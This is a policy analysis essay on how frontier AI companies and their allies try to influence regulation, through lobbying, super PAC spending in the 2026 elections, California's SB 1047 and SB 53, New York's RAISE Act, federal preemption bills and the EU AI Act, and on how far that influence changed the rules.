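Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, and OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the largest increases. The true total could be higher, because the count leaves out the companies' own lobbyists and any advisers who do not have to register. It could also be lower, because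 the count can include a client's whole fee when AI was only one of several subjects, and its search terms include robotics and self-driving cars.

Some of this money came from the developers' opponents. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million. A songwriters' and publishers' society paid more than Anthropic did. AI companies therefore face other well-funded industries when they lobby on copyright, but mostly charities and academics when they lobby on safety testing. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

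Lobbying can be worth its price even if it rarely works. If a rule would cost a company $100 million a year, a $1 million campaign pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of defeating the rule by one percentage point. A company can therefore spend heavily on lobbying and still have very little influence.

In the European Union, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found in 2025 that digital companies were spending €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. The figure covers the whole digital industry and relies on companies' own declarations. Wei and colleagues cite another Corporate Europe Observatory count, in which industry accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the Commission registered in 2023. That is a large advantage in access, although meetings do not necessarily change an official's mind.

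### Supplying technical information

A developer can influence a bill without telling a legislator anything false. Suppose she wants an outside laboratory to test each new model before release. The developer warns her that one of its tests took three months but does not mention that most took two weeks. She has no way of finding this out, so she limits the requirement to a few of the largest models.

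Experts in nine of Wei's interviews worried about this kind of selection. They pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies say little about their training data. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than officials do. But officials need technical advice, and corrections from a company's engineers may improve a rule. The same staffer recalled industry witnesses at a cryptocurrency hearing who mixed useful information with points that suited their employer.

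Companies also send written comments when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 such notices about AI from ten agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared its output with comments they had labelled by hand. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone.

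This result is reassuring about the comments but is weaker evidence about information in general. A company that describes its own unpublished tests gives an agency new information without citing anything. The researchers also excluded reports that commenters attached, where a company might put its data. And an agency could give one comment from OpenAI more weight than fifty from universities.

An agency's citation of a comment does not prove that the comment influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the time that an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments, particularly from well-resourced groups, to show a court that they considered the objections before rejecting them. Other research that Tran and colleagues review found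 that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, so who influences agencies remains an open question.

### Hiring officials and lending staff

A company that hires a former official gains her contacts and her knowledge of how her old office makes decisions. It may also benefit from officials still in government, because those who hope for a similar job have a reason not to offend a potential employer. Lobbying records would not show this second effect.

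Wei's interviewees gave two examples of people moving from government to AI companies. Cédric O, a former French minister known as a critic of the technology industry, joined the French AI developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer went to Microsoft, which later became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The first case shows that a company can seek an exemption through a well-connected former official. In the second, Microsoft's size, rather than the hire, might explain its additional representative.

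The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024, but several expected them to increase once governments had AI rules to enforce. A company will pay well for someone who wrote a rule and knows how the agency will interpret it.

Staff can also move in the other direction. Some government posts exist only because an outside organisation pays for them, and technology companies have funded positions for technically trained staff. According to the former congressional staffer, more technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme kinds of regulation. It is hard to say whether that is capture, because the technical adviser might have talked the office out of an unworkable rule or made the company's preferences look like common sense.

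Birhane and colleagues found ten reports of officials moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official still owned part of a company while in office. That stake is better grounds for suspicion than the move itself, because the official gains from a lenient rule even if the company never asks for one.

### Funding research

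Academics who study large models often need more computing power than a university can afford. Companies can supply it, along with grants, and this support affects which questions researchers study. A company is more likely to provide chips for research that would improve its products than for research that might make them look dangerous.

Company money can shift the balance of published research without changing anyone's conclusions. Suppose ten researchers each publish one paper a year on licensing AI developers, five in favour and five against. A company then gives the five opponents enough money to publish two papers each. Officials who read everything will now find ten papers against licensing and five in favour, although every author has written what they believe. Wei's former staffer described this pattern of companies supporting people who already agree with them.

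Company-funded researchers can still be right, and refusing all company money would leave some important experiments undone. Readers can allow for the bias more easily when a paper discloses its funding, but disclosure does not show which papers were never written for lack of money.

### Framing the debate

Before officials argue about a rule, they have to decide what the problem is. Companies try to influence this decision, for example by telling officials that regulation would let China win an "AI arms race", or that harm comes from the businesses that use a model rather than from its developer. An official who accepts the second claim will write rules for those businesses, such as hospitals and banks, and not for the developer. Wei's interviewees brought up this kind of agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence.

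Companies that favour regulation also influence the rules. Some of the experts thought that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, were setting the agenda for later laws. If a legislature copies one company's policy into a statute, that company can comply cheaply while its competitors have to change what they do. The policy may still be a good model for a law, but the company that wrote it has an interest in seeing it adopted.

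Birhane and colleagues found arguments justifying weak or industry-friendly policy in 49 of the 100 articles they studied. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Politicians often make these arguments themselves. Some learned them from companies, but many had believed for decades before ChatGPT that regulation is bad for business.

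Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How Is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, describe the largest technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs". The paper builds on the political scientist John Kingdon's argument that governments act when a pressing problem, a workable solution and a favourable political mood come together. A policy entrepreneur puts time and money into bringing that about. A consumer group with a draft bill may have to wait years for a scandal to create public demand for it. Khanal and colleagues argue that the largest technology companies can work on the problem, the solution and the politics at the same time, and that they also control the technology. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, for example, made AI an urgent subject for governments around the world.

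The idea explains why large companies have more opportunities than other groups, but these companies can still lose control of the agenda. Few of them probably wanted the 2026 elections to be about data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

### How campaign money is supposed to work

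A super PAC can spend as much as it likes on advertisements for or against a candidate, and the advertisements do not have to persuade anyone about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI. An arm of an AI super PAC network spent about $372,000 on running it. Gober won the nomination and knew that the AI industry had helped him.

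That network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta launched a separate super PAC aimed partly at state AI rules.

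Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First, a rival network that supports stricter safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that Public First could not spend Anthropic's contribution on elections. But the group can use that money for public education, which leaves more of its other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own.

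The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online.

### The Bores primary

The networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI developers. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him. Public First and other groups that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

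Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but Lasher might well have won anyway, because he had been the favourite and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, so the $8 million bought little change in what the district's representative will support.

The money may have been meant to influence politicians elsewhere. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a main purpose of these super PACs is to send a message to other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg much the same. On this theory, Leading the Future wants a legislator who is considering a strict AI bill to remember Bores and drop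 the bill. If this works, the main result will be bills that nobody introduces, and election results won't show that effect.

The fight also hurt Leading the Future. It raised Bores' profile and mobilised advocates of AI safety. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. In November, voters elected Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado to the House. Both had written major state AI laws and had Public First's support, and their wins showed other legislators that they could write such laws and still win.

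### Why the spending totals differ

Journalists have published very different totals for AI money in the 2026 elections, mostly because they counted different things. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), The Intercept's analysis of federal records, covers only the two main networks. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that White runs and Stan cites, covers every AI super PAC White can identify, but only in races for Congress.

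| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $125 million | Donations to Leading the Future | Scripps News |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending on primaries | Sledge |
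| $27 million | All AI groups' spending on the Bores primary | Rogelberg |
| $21.3 million | The two networks' spending on the Bores primary | Sledge |

The two networks' totals add up to at least $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker found. Part of the gap is money spent outside congressional races. Leading the Future, for instance, spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race. Public First also passed $3 million to another committee that supported Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Staff costs and advertisements that name no candidate may account for some of the rest.

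The $27 million total for the Bores primary is higher than Sledge's $21.3 million mainly because Sledge left out other safety groups. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) also gives a figure of nearly $19 million for the groups that supported Bores. The larger total is better for judging the effect on that race, because it did not matter to voters which committee paid for the material they received.

Cryptocurrency money is easy to confuse with AI money. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent $166 million on the midterms, more than both AI networks combined. It had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish candidates who wanted stricter crypto rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future copied this method.

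Some donors have interests in both AI and crypto. The Next Web (2026) reports that Innovation Council Action, another group that opposes strict AI rules, pledged about $100 million and drew on money from both industries. Both industries also spent heavily in the Illinois primaries in March and often lost, according to Fortune (2026).

Donors' personal totals are even less useful as a measure of AI spending, because these donors also care about taxes, crypto and much else. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas alone.

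### What the win rates can and cannot show

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races for Congress, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. The networks chose different kinds of races, so the gap may not mean that money for light regulation worked better.

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so a record like its own could arise without any influence on voters. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning without its help, and eight who each have a 40% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it can expect 38.8 wins from the first group and 3.2 from the second, or 42 out of 48.

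Competitive seats would be a better test of the spending's effect, but there were few of them. By late October, only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future's largest late spending was on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support her, but she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, Republicans who had each received more than $500,000 of support, also lost.

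These defeats do not prove that the money was useless or harmful. Democrats won seats across the country, and most of the Republicans supported by either network in the closest races lost. So Republicans who favoured stricter AI rules also did badly, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. Two Republican members of the House, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Mike Lawler of New York, lost their seats even though Citation Needed, the publisher of Tech Influence Watch, found no AI super PAC spending in their races.

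Graham's supporters spent most of their money after her seat looked to be in danger. If super PACs help candidates who are already in trouble, their money will tend to go to losers even when it gains votes. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to compare Graham with a Republican in a similar state who faced the same national mood but received no AI money. With so few contested races, even a careful comparison could miss a shift of one or two percentage points.

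Voters' hostility to AI may also have made the industry's support a liability. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But people who disliked AI may have had other reasons to vote Democratic, so the poll does not show how many votes the issue changed.

Some political donations seem meant to gain access to lawmakers rather than to win elections. Citation Needed lists $108,887 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, a Republican, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat. Both men lead their parties in the House and held safe seats. Donors who give to both probably want access to whichever party controls the chamber.

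Supporting a candidate's campaign does not guarantee their loyalty afterwards. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, and he came out in favour of state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 of support, takes a position closer to the network's, but he may have held it before receiving that support.

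Leading the Future could still get much of what it wants, because blocking a federal law is easier than passing one. After the election its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If the Republicans vote together, they will have enough seats to block a bill even without Trump's veto. If the next Congress passes no strict AI law, the Republican senators' own views could be enough to explain it.

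## How far have the firms changed the rules that were written?

Frontier AI firms have been more successful at weakening and delaying rules than at getting the laws they want. Legislators in California and New York narrowed AI safety laws after companies objected, and the European Union postponed part of its AI Act. But Congress has not overridden state AI laws, although several firms have asked for this since early 2025 and President Trump supports it. Governments, startups or other industries usually wanted the same changes as the firms, so it is often unclear how much influence the firms had.

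| Rule | Firms' positions | Change made | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, then leaned in favour. Elon Musk of xAI supported it. | Legislators cut a new regulator and most lawsuits before harm. The governor then vetoed the bill. | Startup founders, some academics, California Democrats in Congress |
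| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or EU arrangements to count. Trade groups opposed it. | Legislators removed outside audits and exempted more companies from the main duties. | Startups |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic criticised the first text. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final one. | The governor and sponsors removed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the fines. | The governor, who wanted rules closer to California's |
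| Preemption in Congress (2025–26) | OpenAI and Google asked for it. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium. | Congress has passed nothing. | Trump and Republican leaders |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models (2023) | OpenAI wanted duties to depend on a model's use. Mistral and Aleph Alpha opposed binding rules for models. | Legislators kept binding rules but put the heaviest duties on only the largest models. | France, Germany and Italy |
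| EU Code of Practice (2025) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed one chapter. Meta refused. | Drafters made one risk assessment optional and softened copyright commitments. | The US government, which objected to the code |
| EU Omnibus (2026) | Mistral and other European companies asked for a two-year pause. | Legislators delayed high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months. | Several EU governments |

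### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for dangerous abilities, adopt safeguards and remain able to shut them down. An early version would also have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let the attorney general sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any catastrophe happened.

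Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's AI bill, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). ThePrint reported that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. But Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that all the major AI companies, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to trade groups that did. A trade group doesn't speak for every member on every bill, but its opposition lets a member fight a bill without being named.

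Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Legislators had dropped the Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. They had not met Anthropic's requests on identity checks for cloud customers, the short deadline for reporting incidents, or whistleblower protections, which Anthropic considered too broad.

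This is unusually good evidence of influence, because Anthropic made its requests before the changes and the bill's author, Wiener, acknowledged them. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* credits Anthropic with the limit on lawsuits and quotes Wiener as saying that he had accepted a number of "very reasonable" proposals. But Wiener said he was also responding to many others in the industry, and several members of Congress had complained about the bill before the committee amended it. Anthropic can claim full credit for the changes only if these other critics would have achieved nothing without it.

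A critic quoted in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* accused Anthropic of helping to weaken the bill. Anthropic argued in its letter that companies knew better than regulators which safety practices work, so the law should reward good results and let companies choose their methods. That view is reasonable in a young field, but it also suited Anthropic, which had already written its own safety policy and complained in the letter that some competitors had not.

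The amendments did not satisfy the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of fine-tuning could repair the bill, and asked for a national approach. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the changes but still saw substantial problems. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, according to Bustamante. That was six short of the 54 needed to override a veto, so opponents needed to persuade only Newsom, who vetoed the bill on 29 September.

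### What explains the veto?

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model for something risky. He did not accept OpenAI's argument about federal regulation, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

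These objections cannot fully explain the veto, because they also apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, however people use those models. Newsom might have cared more about the choice of models when the duties were heavier. But the two bills differ most in the duties themselves. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and made it easier to hold developers responsible for a catastrophe. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish what they do about such risks.

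The firms had objected to the heavier duties, but so had people with less money at stake. The Markup (2024) reported that more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against the bill and that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed it, while the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed it, according to Fortune (2024). Not all of these critics were independent of the firms. For example, the startup investor Y Combinator, which signed the founders' letter, owned a stake in OpenAI, according to Transformer.

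Newsom also had his own reasons to protect the industry. Early in his message he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The public broadcaster KQED reported that in the weeks before the veto he had signed an agreement with Nvidia and shown great interest in using AI to solve the state's problems. A governor who thinks this way may veto a strict AI bill without anyone asking him to, as the theory of structural power predicts. The firms' lobbying probably made the veto more likely, but there is no way to tell whether it was decisive.

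### SB 53, the successor

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener used its recommendations to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill a "light-touch approach" in its analysis. The bill would require developers to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, but it set no standard for the protocol to meet.

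The lighter bill faced less opposition. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0. The industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the July version, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it.

SB 53 gave Anthropic a longer deadline for reporting safety incidents, which it had not won a year earlier. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours, which Anthropic considered too short. SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger. Anthropic's complaint may have contributed to the longer deadline, but so might Wiener's need for a bill that Newsom would sign.

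In July the Assembly committee strengthened the bill by adding annual outside audits from 2030. In September legislators removed the audits and raised the annual revenue above which a company must meet the main duties from the committee's $100 million to $500 million. Technology companies had called audits too burdensome in other disputes over AI rules. The committee had worried that there were too few AI auditors, but it had already allowed more than four years for the auditing industry to grow. Pressure from technology companies is therefore the more likely reason for removing the audits. The higher revenue limit helped smaller developers rather than OpenAI, Google or Meta, which all earn far more.

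Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days after these amendments, and KQED described it as the first large AI company to do so. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law lets state officials accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, which is much less than OpenAI asked for.

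KQED presented one view of the result in its headline on the day of signing, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave this view some support by describing SB 53 as a law that turns the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into duties. Such a law is easy for those developers to obey, but they can no longer drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient.

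### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, criticised its vague definitions and large fines. Investors in the industry opposed the bill outright and later funded the campaign against Bores.

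Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after its sponsors agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing risky models, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text close to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

Hochul had her own reasons for these changes. Matching California spares developers from following two different sets of rules, and Trump had just signed his order against state AI laws, so a law like California's may have looked easier to defend. But the sponsors evidently had some bargaining power too, since New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a new office to oversee developers. If either the firms or a wish to match California had decided every provision, New York would probably have adopted California's 15-day deadline.

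The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before Congress received a draft federal law in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related laws. This resemblance makes the firms' influence harder to trace from meetings in one state alone, because a state that borrows another's text also borrows the concessions in it. A firm that won a longer deadline in California could get the same deadline elsewhere without lobbying for it.

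In Utah, the federal government helped stop a frontier AI bill. HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In a February 2026 letter, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The firms may have encouraged the letter, but the administration had already committed to opposing such laws. The bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

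### Attempts in Congress to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws on AI. Two months later the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt. It was also opposed by 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who wanted to keep their own powers.

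Senators tried to rescue the moratorium by tying it to broadband money, and two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, briefly agreed on a five-year version. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That vote understates the moratorium's support, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

Republican leaders tried again in Congress that November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Supporters hoped to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but dropped the idea in early December. Trump issued his executive order a week later,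 which suggests that he and the industry's allies did not have the votes.

The third attempt, the Great American AI Act, offered safety rules in return for a three-year block on state laws about how developers build AI models. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the draft in June 2026. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The block would have covered a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

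Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that technology companies would use the draft's preemption clause to get state laws struck down in court. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet, but worse than nothing because of that clause.

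Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Its preemption clause was much narrower than the draft's. In exchange, large developers would accept more than any state had demanded in 2025. They would have to undergo an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of recent AI spending would also have to give licensed outside experts continuous access to their records. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

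Between May 2025 and July 2026, the firms' allies asked for progressively less preemption and offered more regulation in exchange. The firms' weakness in Congress only partly explains this. Bullock reports that the debate shifted remarkably after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities, and that White House officials began to take security risks more seriously. Some firms may also have changed their minds about audits. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's audience in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported auditing.

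Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's November 2026 rewrite, which would let stricter state laws stand, would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to these changes by 1 December. He had hoped for a floor vote that month, but neither chamber has passed the bill, and it will expire with this Congress in January unless they act before then.

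A federal minimum of this kind would give the firms little of what they wanted from preemption, since they would still have to follow every stricter state law. Courts would also have to decide which state laws are stricter. For instance, if a state requires faster incident reports than the federal law but sets smaller fines, a judge could reasonably rule either way.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

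The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and set no separate duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI argued in a 2022 paper for European officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, even if someone could use it for high-risk purposes. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

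France, Germany and Italy tried to remove these duties in November 2023, during the final negotiations. They proposed codes of conduct for developers instead, with no penalties at first. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had argued for much the same thing. The two firms wanted regulators to focus on how AI is used, which would have moved the burden to companies that build products on their models.

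The three governments and their companies lost the main argument, but they got a narrower law than Parliament had wanted. The final text, agreed in December, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright law. Developers of models above the Act's 10^25 threshold must also test them for serious risks and report incidents. Probably only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini were above the threshold at the time. Developers of smaller models who publish the parameters are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

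The timing suggests that Mistral influenced France, since the company was founded only in 2023 and had hired a former French minister. France could also have acted without lobbying, because President Emmanuel Macron wanted a French competitor to OpenAI and said openly that strict rules might prevent one. Italy took the same side without having a developer of similar importance, so a government did not need a national champion to oppose the rules.

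### The Code of Practice and the Omnibus

The AI Act left the details of these duties to a Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it between late 2024 and July 2025 with comments from about 1,000 participants. The experts also met model developers in separate workshops, and campaign groups complained that this gave the developers privileged access.

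Early drafts required developers of the largest models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made this assessment optional and softened several commitments on copyright, although writers and music companies wanted stronger ones. These changes suited the developers, but the drafters also had a legal reason to make the assessment optional, because the Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too.

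The developers did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Omnibus was a clearer success for industry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one. The Omnibus of 2026 delayed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties for AI inside products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028.

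The companies' letter was one of several pressures on the Commission. Sweden's prime minister and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had also called for a pause because they feared for Europe's competitiveness. The standards bodies were also late with their technical standards, and without these a company that makes hiring software would have had to guess how to comply. That would have been a good reason for a delay even if no company had lobbied. The late standards also explain why the companies got more of what they wanted on high-risk uses than on general-purpose models. They had asked for a pause on both, but the duties for general-purpose models had taken effect in August 2025 and stayed in force.

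### Why are firms better at blocking than at passing laws?

A single governor can block a bill, but many people have to agree to pass one. Newsom could block SB 1047 alone, and Hochul could demand changes to RAISE because she could veto it. A federal preemption law needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and normally the president's signature. Jung argued in June 2026 that it would need Democratic votes even though Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. The firms could therefore have much more success blocking bills in Sacramento than passing preemption in Washington, even if they were equally persuasive in both places.

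Procedure is only part of the explanation, because delaying the AI Act took a new law, the Omnibus, which the Parliament and the Council both had to approve. European governments had their own economic reasons to vote for it. In the American fight over preemption, by contrast, governors and attorneys general of both parties stood to lose power and could appeal directly to their states' senators. In both places, the outcome depended heavily on what other officials already wanted.

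The firms' disagreements have had limited effect. Anthropic's cautious approval did not save SB 1047, and its opposition was a minor part of the campaign against the moratorium. Disagreement may help legislators more when a bill is moderate. For example, Wiener could answer critics of SB 53 by pointing out that a large developer had endorsed it.

These cases were also all public fights, so they leave out any clause a legislator dropped before publishing a draft. Most of the firms' successes at that stage would be cases of blocking, so the firms are probably even better at blocking than the public record suggests.

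Blocked rules sometimes return soon afterwards. California enacted a frontier AI law within a year of the SB 1047 veto, though without the ban on unreasonably risky models. Outside audits, which California's legislators removed in September 2025, reappeared in a federal bill in July 2026.

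## How do states influence regulators and the firms themselves?

Governors, presidents and European ministers shaped many AI rules for their own reasons. A president can fire an official, which no company can do, and can also sue a state or cancel a contract. Governments also pressure other countries' regulators by threatening to restrict trade and travel.

### The president and the agencies

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 and gave its five commissioners seven-year terms. A president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these grounds, and wrote that their continued service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firings 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters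 Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that the Court discarded a 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners. Congress can now protect an agency's heads from dismissal only if the agency exercises no executive power.

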